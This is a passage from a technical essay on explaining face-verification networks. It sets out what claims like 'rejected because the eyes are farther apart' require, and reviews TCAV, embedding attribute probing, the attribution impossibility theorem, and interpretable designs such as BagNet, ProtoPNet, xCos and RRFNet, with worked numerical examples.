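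Estrada-Real and colleagues judged the explanations by reading a few difficult cases for each model, including its most confident mistakes. They had no correct explanations for comparison. Gemma gave two different people a similarity of 0.92 and described the shape of their eyes, the bridge and tip of the nose and the structure of the mouth as nearly identical. The researchers found this explanation specific and consistent with the photographs, even though the verdict was wrong. Comparing an explanation with the photographs can show that it describes the faces correctly, but not that the features it names produced the score.

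Written justifications were most useful for photographs with several people. In one case they revealed that two models had compared the wrong faces, which the scores alone could not have shown, and a third model used this to correct the answer. An operator could do the same because they can see who is in the picture, though they could not tell by looking whether the score depended on the nose.

### The place and the property

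Suppose one verifier compares the distance between the pupils and another compares the colour of the irises. Covering the eyes removes both kinds of information, so an occlusion map can mark the same region for both systems. Both maps are correct, and either could get an excellent score in the inpainting game, which only tests whether a map locates the altered pixels.

A traveller who sees red over the eyes learns that the evidence for the rejection came from that region. The map does not show whether the problem was the spacing of the eyes, their colour, the shape of the lids, a reflection on a pair of glasses or a shadow, so the traveller cannot tell whether taking off the glasses or standing in better light would help. To find out, someone has to change one of these while leaving the eyes in view.

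## Saying a network decided because of a measurable feature

Suppose the gate's operator tells the traveller, "The network rejected the match because the eyes are further apart in one photograph." Anyone with the measurements could check this explanation if the verifier added up measured differences. When the verifier is a deep network, the explanation contains four separate claims, and evidence for one may not show whether the other three are true.

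### The four claims behind "because"

Let A be the passport photograph, B the photograph taken at the gate, and B* a copy of B altered only so that the distance between the eyes matches that in A. The network rejected the pair A and B, so their similarity s(A, B) is below the threshold t.

| Claim | What it means here | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | The embedding contains the distance between the eyes | A formula recovers the distance from the embeddings of new faces |
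| Effect | Changing the distance alone changes the decision | s(A, B*) reaches t |
| Specificity | Equally large changes to other features do not change it | The similarity stays below t when the nose or mouth changes instead |
| Generality | The same is true of other pairs | The tests of effect and specificity succeed on many pairs |

The verifier with three measurements shows that a feature can have an effect on a decision without specificity. For the pair with three equal differences, removing the eye difference would have led to a match, but so would removing either of the other two.

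A feature can also be readable from an embedding but have little effect on the network's decision. Suppose the third number of an embedding is 0.1 for wide-set eyes and −0.1 for close-set ones. A formula can then recover the spacing perfectly. But the embeddings (3, 4, 0.1) and (3, 4, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 24.99/25.01, or 0.999, so no sensible threshold would separate them.

Changing only the distance between the eyes is also difficult. Moving the eyes apart brings each eye closer to the temple, and the verifier's alignment step then rescales the photograph. If the aligner scaled faces by the eyes only, and the distance between them were widened from 40 to 44 pixels, it would shrink the whole photograph by 9%. The network would then receive a face with the original eye spacing but a smaller nose and mouth. An aligner that also used the mouth would leave the eyes slightly farther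 apart and the other features slightly smaller. A claim that the network decided because of the distance between the eyes therefore needs to specify what that distance is relative to, such as the width of the face.

### Concept activation vectors

Engineers usually want to ask about features that are not inputs to the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces TCAV, a method that lets the user define a concept with example pictures, such as pictures of striped objects. TCAV runs these pictures and a random set through the network up to some layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations of the concept pictures.

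Write f(x) for the layer's activations on picture x, and h for the part of the network that turns these into the score for a class, such as "zebra". The sensitivity of the score to the concept is its slope along v:

S(x) = limit of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε as ε approaches 0 = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes means that a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of zebra pictures.

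Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of the network GoogLeNet, "dotted" had high scores as a concept for zebras but failed this test.

They also tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could partly check. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. A network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely followed this accuracy. Fifty people looked at heat maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

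If a concept vector separates new examples, that is evidence that the concept can be read from the network's activations. The TCAV score adds some generality because it covers a whole class, but it is weaker evidence that the concept affects the network's decisions. The score is based on an infinitely small step along v inside the network, and the shifted activations may not correspond to any possible photograph. It also counts only the sign of each effect, not its size, so a concept that barely matters can score as high as one that matters a great deal.

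A face verifier poses a further problem because it has no classes. An engineer could replace the class score with the similarity to a fixed photograph A. For embeddings a and b of length 1 with similarity s, the slope at b is

a · v − s (b · v)

Suppose two faces have the embeddings (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) and (0.33, 0.67, 0.67), with a similarity of 0.89, and the first coordinate is the direction for wide-set eyes. The slope of the similarity along that direction is 0.67 − 0.89 × 0.33, or about 0.37, at the second face and about −0.26 at the first. Moving one face's eyes farther apart makes the pair more alike if the other face has wider-set eyes, and usually less alike if it does not. Over many pairs, positive and negative slopes would therefore be about equally common even if the verifier relied heavily on eye spacing, and a test that compares the share of positive slopes with 0.5 would discard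 the concept. An engineer would have to look at the size of the slopes instead.

### What a face embedding contains

In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to predict 113 attributes from the embeddings of FaceNet and ArcFace, using labelled photographs from CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. They weighted both answers equally when measuring accuracy, so guessing would score 50%. They called an attribute easily predictable if accuracy was above 90% on all predictions, and predictable if it passed 90% only on the half in which the classifier was most confident. Of the 113 attributes, 39 were easily predictable, 35 were predictable and 39 were neither.

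Many of the attributes that passed were ones a verifier should not need. Using ArcFace embeddings of CelebA photographs, the classifier recognised hats with 92.8% accuracy and glasses with 90.6%, but a big nose with only 75.8% and narrow eyes with 60.7%. The embeddings retain information about hats and glasses even though training is supposed to make a verifier ignore them. The eye labels covered shape, colour, bags under the eyes and whether the eyes were open, but not the distance between them.

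Some of the high accuracy figures may reflect correlations between labels. The classifier recognised lipstick with 91.4% accuracy, but it also identified a person's sex with 98.4% accuracy, and hardly any of the men in CelebA wear lipstick. It could therefore get many lipstick labels right from sex alone, even if the embedding contained no information about lipstick. Terhörst and colleagues give a similar explanation for the label "attractive woman", which correlates with make-up and jewellery. They also warn that low accuracy does not prove that a property is absent from the embedding, because the classifier may be too simple to find it or may have had too few examples. Their results support only claims that a property can be read from the embedding, and even those claims are subject to the reservation about correlated labels.

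Plesh, Križaj and colleagues, in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, looked for directions that correspond to particular changes in a face. They blended one region, such as the nose, from many people into the same face and embedded each resulting image. Subtracting the average of these embeddings from each one left only the variation due to the exchanged region. After repeating this for many faces, they used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the embeddings varied most.

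The researchers named each direction by moving an embedding along it and using a decoder network to turn the result back into a picture. Across three face networks, the main directions for the nose seemed to correspond to its length, the prominence of its bridge and its width. Those for the eye region seemed to correspond to sunken or shadowed eyes, eyebrow thickness and iris colour. Eye spacing was not among them. The leading direction for the lower face was facial hair, which worried the researchers because a man can shave between two photographs.

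For head pose, lighting and expression, they used labelled photographs and took the difference between two average embeddings, for example those of smiling and neutral faces. They also fitted linear regressions for pose and lighting. The direction for pose turned the head in the decoded image in one network but did not work properly in the other two. When they plotted the average embeddings for five head angles, the points formed a horseshoe, which no straight line can follow. In the ArcFace network, the direction for lighting also changed other features of the face.

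This is better evidence of readability than a classifier's accuracy, because the blended faces differ in only one region, so correlations between the nose and the rest of the face cannot produce the result. The directions also worked on a face from another data set. However, the researchers named the directions by looking at decoded pictures, and the decoder may have filled in details that usually go together in real faces. Plesh and colleagues did not test whether moving along a direction turns a match into a non-match. Their blended photographs would be a good starting point for that test.

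### From regions to measurements

Another approach starts with the words people use for faces. In *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) divided each photograph into 13 regions, including the background, and removed the same region from both photographs. They interpreted the change in similarity as xFace does. To focus on regions that matter to the network in general, they first ranked the regions with Kernel SHAP on each of 200 photographs and combined the rankings by a vote.

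Large regions tend to change the score more because they are large, so the researchers divided each change by the region's area in one photograph and again by its area in the other. This is one way to make changes "equally large", but it strongly favours small regions. Suppose that hiding the forehead, 10% of each picture, lowers the similarity by 0.10, and hiding an eyebrow, 2% of each, lowers it by 0.01. The eyebrow has a fifth of the forehead's area in each picture, so its change is weighted 5 × 5 = 25 times as heavily. The eyebrow then comes out as two and a half times as important as the forehead.

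Doh and colleagues treat the spacing between the eyes as a relation among several parts, and remove regions cumulatively to capture such relations. But removing both eyes also removes their colour and shape, so the method tests how a region affects the score for one pair of images and doesn't test the effect of a measurement such as eye spacing.

Their later paper, *Found in Translation* (2025), uses three sets of regions, the finest with 30, and adds descriptions written by language models. It also compares three ways of ranking regions. One method sorts photographs by embedding length and counts how many places a photograph moves when a region is hidden. This is a doubtful choice for a verifier that uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. If hiding the eyes rotated an embedding by 90 degrees without changing its length, the photograph would keep its place even though its similarity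 to the original fell from 1 to 0.

People in the user study preferred these explanations to pixel heat maps. That preference is useful to know when designing a display for border guards, but it is not evidence that the explanations faithfully describe how the network decided.

In *Visual and textual explainability for a biometric verification system*, Cascone, Pero and Proença (2023) generated captions that name the two main attributes in which two people differ. They used their own autoencoder to extract these attributes from parts of the face. Like the texts of vision-language models, the captions describe the faces, so they support none of the four claims about a separate network that rejected the pair.

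### Moving the eyes

In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) took frontal photographs of 48 women and used Photoshop to move the eyes closer together or further apart and the mouth up or down. In other copies, they replaced the eyes or the mouth with those of another woman. They then used two face networks to measure the cosine distance between opposite versions of the same face, such as those with close-set and wide-set eyes.

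Both networks responded to every kind of edit, and moving features changed the embeddings more than replacing them did. Moving the mouth had a larger effect than moving the eyes. The distances for individual pairs of pictures had a correlation of 0.92 between the two networks, so the result probably does not depend on the details of one architecture.

The edits differed in size, though. The researchers moved features until the person editing could just notice the change, without a numerical limit, and moving features altered the pixels more than replacing them did. They therefore compared the distances between embeddings with those between the raw pictures. The two distances were similar for replaced features, but the embedding distances were larger for moved features. They conclude that the networks amplify information about spacing. This conclusion is reasonable, but it relies on pixel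 distance, which is a poor measure of how much a face has changed.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the traveller's sentence. It shows that eye spacing affects the embedding of many faces, though all were of women photographed from the front. Strehle and colleagues did not apply a threshold, so the experiment does not show how often changing the spacing would reverse a decision. It also does not show that the effect is specific to eye spacing, since moving the mouth changed the embedding more.

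In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) first compared different people, using CelebA photographs of 1,965 celebrities and five networks. For most of the 40 attributes, distances between two people who shared the attribute were distributed differently from distances between two who did not. The differences tended to be larger for attributes that stay the same across photographs of a person, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.66 in absolute value. This is desirable in a verifier, but sex, hairstyle and make-up vary together across celebrities, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

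For variation within one person, they used a generator that can alter the age, pose, hair colour, expression or lighting of an artificial face. They also changed brightness, hue and image quality directly. At each embedding e, they found the direction v(e) in which a small change in an attribute moves it, and scaled this direction to length 1. They then averaged

1 − v(e) · v(e′)

over nearby embeddings e and e′ of the same person. The result is 0 if the change always moves embeddings in the same direction, and about 1 if the directions are unrelated. Low values, which the researchers interpret as sensitivity, occurred for head angle and age, and high ones for lighting and contrast. When they trained the networks further on faces that varied in only one attribute, the value for that attribute rose more than it did after training on any other attribute, which supports their interpretation.

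The measure shows how consistently the embedding moves, but not how far. An attribute that shifts every embedding slightly in the same direction would therefore look very influential. The results support readability and some generality, and they show that controlled edits move the embedding, but not that those edits change decisions.

Leroy and colleagues deliberately discarded the length. They argue that no change in hairstyle is equivalent to a given change in lighting, because the two have no common scale. This is a serious problem for specificity, and it also affects measurements that share a unit. Suppose the similarity falls by 0.020 for each pixel of difference in eye spacing and by 0.015 for each pixel of difference in mouth width. Per pixel, the eyes matter more. But if people typically differ by 3 pixels in eye spacing and 6 in mouth width, these differences lower the similarity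 by 0.06 and 0.09, and the mouth matters more. A claim of specificity for a deep network needs a common scale, such as the standard deviations Kanade used, and the explanation should state that scale.

### Two measurements that almost always agree

Even with a common scale, two measurements may be too closely related for us to separate their effects on a decision. People whose pupils are far apart usually have a wide gap between the inner corners of their eyes. For a pair of photographs, let d₁ be the difference in pupil distance and d₂ the difference in the gap between the inner corners, both in standard deviations. Consider three verifiers that refuse a pair if a weighted sum of d₁ and d₂ is above 0.9, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) respectively.

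If d₁ and d₂ were always equal, the three verifiers would make the same decision on every pair, and no number of real photographs could show which measurement mattered. Suppose instead that d₁ and d₂ always differ by 0.05, with either one equally likely to be larger, and that d₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The first two verifiers then disagree on 2.5% of pairs, all of them within 0.05 of the threshold. An observer whose measurements are off by more than 0.05 could learn little even from those pairs.

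A researcher can separate the two measurements by taking a pair of photographs in which both measurements differ by 1.2 and editing one photograph so that only one measurement matches.

| Weights | Original pair (1.2, 1.2) | Pupil distance matched (0, 1.2) | Inner corners matched (1.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.2, refused | 0, accepted | 1.2, refused |
| (0, 1) | 1.2, refused | 1.2, refused | 0, accepted |
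| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.2, refused | 0.6, accepted | 0.6, accepted |

The two edits together identify the verifier only if it treats edited faces as it treats ordinary ones. It may not, because moving the pupils but not the corners of the eyes makes a face look wall-eyed or cross-eyed, and a network may have seen hardly any such faces in training. For example, a verifier might use only d₁ when the two measurements roughly agree but refuse every pair in which they differ by more than 0.5. It would refuse both edited pairs, and an examiner might conclude that neither measurement matters, although d₁ alone decides every ordinary case.

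Smaller edits avoid this problem if the examiner can see the score as well as the decision. Increasing d₁ by 0.05 and leaving d₂ alone raises the three scores by 0.05, 0 and 0.025, and the face still looks normal. The examiner must still check that the editing program changed nothing else, and learns only how the verifier behaves near that pair.

An examiner with full access to these three verifiers could read their weights, but a deep network has no weight labelled "pupil distance". Researchers have begun using sparse autoencoders to search face embeddings for separate features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding as a few active entries from a large dictionary. If the two measurements cannot be separated, an explanation can still group them, for example as "the spacing of the eyes", and give the group a single share of the score.

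### The attribution impossibility theorem

Correlated features cause a different problem when engineers retrain a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can have three desirable properties at once. Let φⱼ(f) be the importance that some method, such as SHAP, assigns to feature j in model f, averaged over many inputs. The three properties are:

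- **Faithful:** if φⱼ(f) is greater than φₖ(f), the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other, without ties.

"Faithful" has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere in the study of explanations. It means only that the ranking agrees with the importance numbers, which may themselves misrepresent what the model computes.

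The theorem assumes that for two correlated features j and k, training can produce a model f that gives j more importance and a model f′ that gives k more. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The proof takes four lines:

1. By assumption, φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′).
2. A complete ranking must put one of the features first, say j. (If it puts k first, the same argument works with f and f′ exchanged.)
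3. A stable ranking must also put j above k for f′.
4. A ranking faithful to f′ must put k above j, which is a contradiction.

The verifiers with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are an example of f and f′. They make almost the same decisions, but one gives all the importance to the pupils and the other to the inner corners of the eyes.

The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Their Lean files contain 305 theorems and lemmas, and the central theorem needs no assumption beyond the Rashomon property. A given training procedure may not have this property. Correlation between measurements does not guarantee it, because a procedure might always produce networks that rely more on the measurement that is easier to extract from the pixels.

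The property is plausible when two features, j and k, are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the two inputs of a model that relies more on j then gives an equally accurate model that relies more on k. If the training procedure doesn't favor either feature, it is equally likely to produce either model, so two independently trained models rank the features in opposite orders half the time. On a breast cancer dataset, the most unstable pair of features changed order in 48% of comparisons.

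In a survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable importance rankings. The true share may be higher, because the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting a pair of features that changed order in 10% of comparisons. In lending, for example, income and the ratio of debt to income are often strongly correlated, and SHAP may rank either as the main factor depending on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Retraining the model could then change the reason given to a rejected applicant, even if the decision stayed the same.

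The remedy gives up completeness. An engineer trains M models with different seeds, averages the importance of each feature and reports a tie if the data do not clearly separate two features. For each pair, the test divides the average difference in importance by its standard error:

Z = (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

If Z lies between −1.96 and 1.96, the two features share a rank. In simulations with correlated features, pairs changed order in 16–19% of comparisons, and averaging 25 models reduced this to 3–4%.

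The number of models needed depends on how much the features differ in importance. To keep the share of wrong orders below 5%, M must be at least about 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the true difference in average importance and σ is the standard deviation of the difference from model to model. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. If it is 0.15 of σ, about 120 are needed. If the features are exactly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models can establish an order, so a tie is the correct answer. Training 25 models is easy for a table of loan applications but takes a lot of computation for a face network. Researchers would also first have to measure the importance of eye spacing in each face network, since the inputs are pixels.

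### One fixed network and many retrained ones

The gate runs only one network, and sorting that network's features by importance gives a faithful and complete ranking, provided that no two have exactly the same importance. The theorem rules out that this ranking will also be correct for every network that the same training procedure could have produced.

Averaging can even give the wrong answer about the network at the gate. The verifiers with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), which fairly describes what training tends to produce but is false of both verifiers. If the gate runs the first verifier, it refused the traveller because of the pupils, even if a retrained one would have refused the same pair because of the inner corners. Caraker and colleagues accept this distinction, and for someone debugging a deployed model they recommend reporting that model's own values alongside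 the average, with a warning that the model's values are unstable.

Uncertainty about one fixed network is a different problem from instability between training runs, and can exist without it. Suppose that training always produces the weights (1, 0). An observer who sees only decisions on real faces still cannot distinguish this verifier from one with the weights (0, 1). Training more networks would not help this observer, but a careful edit or access to the weights might. If the weights vary between training runs, the traveller can learn from a full examination of the network at the gate why it refused the match, but not whether the reason will still be true after the next software update.

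## Face verifiers whose score is a sum of parts

Engineers could examine the network at the gate more easily if its score were a sum of parts, as the scores of the oldest systems were. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for building models that way from the start. An explanation that agreed with a model on every input could replace the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong on some inputs. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and its users cannot tell which.

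An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The formula depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in such data, so the formula could fit well even if COMPAS never used race.

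The claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. "The system would have accepted this pair if the eyes had matched" can be exactly true without standing in for the model. Rudin objects that such partial explanations leave out too much. For example, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same for one photograph of a dog.

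Many engineers accept opaque models because they expect clear ones to be less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth and criticises a well-known chart of it from the US defence research agency DARPA because the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by using readable models to find mistakes in the data. In Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

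All this evidence comes from tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Rudin also suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This rule would affect border gates only if someone could build an interpretable face verifier as accurate as the black boxes.

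### Adding up evidence from patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, a classifier that uses a deep network to calculate how strongly each small patch of a picture, on its own, supports each class. It then averages these values over all patches. A patch therefore has the same effect whatever the rest of the picture contains, so five loose wheels would be stronger evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

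BagNet's top five guesses included the right class 87.6% of the time when it used patches of 33 by 33 pixels in pictures 224 pixels wide. The patches also showed that BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera.

BagNet's maps also found image regions that mattered to other networks. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that a map ranked highest and measured how much probability ResNet-50, an ordinary deep network, still gave its leading class. The probability fell to 0.29 with a BagNet map, but only to 0.49 with integrated gradients calculated on ResNet-50 itself. This suggests that ordinary networks rely on much the same local evidence, although they can also combine it in ways BagNet cannot.

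### Prototypes and unfamiliar faces

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed for recognising birds, justifies its answers by pointing to examples. It stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and each prototype is the embedding of a patch from a training photograph of that species. For a new photograph, the network computes a 7 × 7 grid of patch embeddings and finds the distance d from each prototype to the nearest one. It turns this distance into a similarity,

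log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a small constant, and adds up the similarities with a weight for each species. One red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.50 for its head and 4.39 for its wing. Compared with ordinary versions of the same six networks, ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and with two of them it gained.

The method works because the woodpecker's head counts towards the class "woodpecker", but a verifier has no class for the traveller. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2023) met the same obstacle when they adapted LIME to faces in *An Explainable Model-Agnostic Algorithm for CNN-based Biometrics Verification*. Prototypes from the training set would show the noses and chins of other people, and no weight would connect them to the traveller. An engineer could measure how closely each photograph resembles those noses and chins, then compare the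 results. But the explanation would then be that both noses resemble a stranger's to the same degree, which doesn't answer the traveller's question. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on prototype models in *This looks like what?* and found only preliminary work on classes absent from training.

A match with a prototype is also vague. Elhadri and colleagues note that it does not show whether the shape, colour or texture was similar, and Brendel and Bethge had warned earlier that two similar embeddings need not share anything a person would recognise. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore applies a further explanation method to ProtoPNet's prototypes, even though ProtoPNet was meant to explain its own decisions.

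### Comparing two faces cell by cell

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *xCos*, avoided prototypes by comparing the two photographs directly. Their verifier keeps a 7 × 7 grid of embeddings for each face, calculates the cosine similarity c for each of the 49 cells, and adds up the results:

s = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₉c₄₉

The weights add up to 1, and an extra network, the attention module, sets them for each pair. Lin and colleagues trained the score to match the similarity from an ArcFace network, and the two had a correlation of 0.98 on 6,000 pairs. Accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild was 99.35%, against 99.45% for an ordinary network trained in the same way. For one wrongly rejected pair, the maps showed that a hand in front of the face had lowered the score, so an operator could have asked the person to move the hand.

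However, the weights also need to be explained. Suppose only two cells count, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a score of 0.76, while equal weights give 0.55. A threshold of 0.6 falls between these scores, so the decision depends on the weights, which are set by an attention module that is itself a small deep network.

*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) points out the more serious problem that each cell in xCos has the whole photograph as its receptive field, meaning that any part of the photograph can affect it. The cell over the mouth may therefore carry information about the eyes. Engineers must also train xCos together with its network. Huber and colleagues tried its trained parts on other networks too, but compared heat maps only for ArcFace, the one network for which Lin and colleagues had provided a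 trained version.

### From an average to a sum over pairs

Ozturk and colleagues cut the aligned photograph into overlapping patches before any network processes it, so each patch's embedding depends only on that patch. Their simpler design uses a separate network for each position, except that mirror-image positions on the left and right share one. The score is a weighted sum of the similarities between corresponding patches, with the same weights for every pair of faces. This is very close to Brunelli and Poggio's sum, except that each term comes from a deep network instead of a geometric measurement.

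This design has trouble with turned heads, because the nose in one photograph may lie where the cheek is in the other. Ozturk and colleagues therefore also built RRFNet, the restricted receptive field network, which uses one network for all patches and averages their embeddings. Write a₁, …, a_K for the patch embeddings of photograph A and b₁, …, b_K for those of photograph B. Cosine similarity ignores length, so dividing the sums by K makes no difference:

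s = (a₁ + … + a_K) · (b₁ + … + b_K) / (N_A N_B)

Here N_A is the length of the vector a₁ + … + a_K, and N_B is the length of b₁ + … + b_K. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every patch of A with every patch of B:

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ) / (N_A N_B)

A patch of 28 by 28 pixels, moved in steps of 14 pixels, fits into the photograph in 49 positions. RRFNet omits four positions at each corner, which leaves 33 patches and 33 × 33 = 1,089 pairs. The version with 56-pixel patches uses five patches and so has 25 pairs.

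Suppose each face has two patches, an upper and a lower one. Their embeddings are (2, 1) and (1, 3) in photograph A, and (3, 1) and (1, 2) in photograph B. The sums are (3, 4) and (4, 3), both of length 5, so N_A N_B is 25.

| Patches compared | Product | Contribution to the similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Upper A, upper B | 7 | 0.28 |
| Upper A, lower B | 4 | 0.16 |
| Lower A, upper B | 6 | 0.24 |
| Lower A, lower B | 7 | 0.28 |
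| Total | 24 | 0.96 |

Rotating all the embeddings together changes none of these products. In this respect the table is better than one that splits the similarity by coordinate.

The terms that compare different places help when the head turns between photographs. Among pairs of photographs of the same person in Labeled Faces in the Wild, 46% of patches had their closest match at the same position in the other photograph. In CFP-FP, a collection with large changes of pose, only 20% did. But these terms make the table harder to read. Only 33 of the 1,089 terms compare the same place in both photographs, and few people would accept a resemblance between one photograph's chin and the other's forehead as a reason for the decision.

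### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Ozturk and colleagues trained their verifiers and an ArcFace network in the same setting and tested them on seven benchmarks. Of these, CPLFW contains photos of turned heads, and Hadrian tests verification across changes in facial hair. The averages below cover all seven.

| Verifier | Average accuracy (%) | CPLFW (%) | Hadrian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, whole face | 95.09 | 94.50 | 93.70 |
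| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 92.75 | 93.28 | 86.15 |
| Fixed weights, 28-pixel patches | 93.12 | 90.32 | 93.60 |
| Fixed weights, 56-pixel patches | 95.18 | 93.70 | 95.65 |
| RRFNet, 28-pixel patches | 95.07 | 94.57 | 94.47 |
| RRFNet, 56-pixel patches | 95.46 | 94.98 | 95.80 |
| RRFNet, 56-pixel patches, 40% masked in training | 95.69 | 95.25 | 96.52 |

The 28-pixel RRFNet performs about as well as ArcFace, although each of its patches covers only a sixteenth of the photograph. The best 56-pixel version is 0.60 points ahead of ArcFace. About two thirds of that lead comes from Hadrian, which makes sense because shaving off a beard doesn't change the upper patches. Masking some patches during training probably matters little. It raised the average for 56-pixel patches here, but when Ozturk and colleagues used a smaller training set, the version without masking did best. The lead over ArcFace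 was larger with that set, at 1.35 points.

These results support Rudin's view of the trade-off, at least for a mild constraint on the model. Its inventors prefer RRFNet, but the fixed-weight design also looks better in these results than that preference suggests. With 56-pixel patches, it matches ArcFace on average, and its table has only nine rows, each comparing the same place in both photographs. It does worse on turned heads, but this matters less at a border gate, which compares two frontal photographs.

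RRFNet's main drawback is its computing time. The 28-pixel version took 81 hours to train, compared with 17 for ArcFace, and takes 0.29 seconds to compare a pair on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.11. The 0.29 seconds includes the explanation, whereas an xFace map takes about a minute.

### A comparison across different networks

Ozturk and colleagues also compared heat maps by insertion and deletion, measuring how the similarity of genuine pairs changes as the marked regions are added or removed.

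| Map | Network | LFW: insertion (higher is better) | LFW: deletion (lower is better) | CFP-FP: insertion | CFP-FP: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ArcFace | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| xSSAB | ArcFace | 0.660 | 0.481 | 0.588 | 0.476 |
| xFace | ArcFace | 0.787 | 0.282 | 0.805 | 0.262 |
| xCos | xCos | 0.647 | 0.250 | 0.532 | 0.354 |
| RRFNet, 28-pixel | RRFNet | 0.822 | 0.199 | 0.852 | 0.166 |
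| RRFNet, 56-pixel | RRFNet | 0.819 | 0.223 | 0.829 | 0.208 |

RRFNet has the best scores, but the table compares networks as well as maps. If similarity falls faster in one network than in another no matter which part of the face is removed, every map for that network gets a better deletion score, even a random one. Testing a random map and an xFace map on RRFNet would show how much of its lead comes from the explanation. Ozturk and colleagues report random maps only for ArcFace.

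In a further test on pairs of photos of different people, blurring the regions that contributed most to the score, typically the nose and eyes, sharply lowered the similarity. In pairs showing the same person, blurring the regions that contributed least, often the hair, raised the similarity of some pairs but did not change the overall rate of false non-matches. So the maps locate evidence the score depends on, but they did not provide an easy way to correct wrongly rejected pairs.

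### What the sum leaves unexplained

The contributions in RRFNet add up exactly to the similarity score, but they do not predict the score when a patch is removed. In the example with two patches, the lower patch of B contributes 0.16 + 0.28 = 0.44. Subtracting this from 0.96 leaves 0.52, which would be a refusal at a threshold of 0.8. However, leaving the patch out of the average reduces the second sum to (3, 1), with a length of 3.16, and the similarity becomes 13 / (5 × 3.16) = 0.82, which is still a match. Neither upper patch has changed, but their contribution rises from 0.28 to 0.44 because the normalising term N_A N_B depends on every patch in both photographs. Subtraction does give the correct score in the old table of eye, nose and mouth differences and in the fixed-weight design.

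The split between patches is also partly arbitrary. Adding (1, 1) to the embedding of every upper patch and subtracting it from the embedding of every lower one leaves the sums unchanged, so the verifier makes the same decisions, but the two upper patches now contribute 0.64 instead of 0.28. RRFNet does not receive the position of a patch, but it could learn to tell an eye from a mouth and so produce such a shift. Training with the average embedding alone does not favor one split over the other.

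The old difficulty remains inside each patch. A 28-pixel patch consists of 2,352 numbers, which pass through about as many layers as a whole face does in ArcFace. If the patch over the left eye lowers the score, the sum, like a heat map, does not show which property of the eye was responsible. When the pupils are 40 pixels apart, no patch contains both, so the distance between them can affect the score only through the position of each eye within its own patches. The claim that the network refused the traveller because of this distance is as hard to test as before, and testing it still requires changing the distance alone. Engineers do gain certainty about the form of the calculation outside the patches, which also makes an explanation of one decision more informative about others.

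### Groups instead of single features

The parts of a sum can be too small to explain a score. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that attributions to single features must fail for some simple functions. For example, a score might gain one point if the left eye and the nose are both visible, and another if the nose and the right eye are. The attributions l, n and r of the left eye, the nose and the right eye should predict the score for every set of visible parts.

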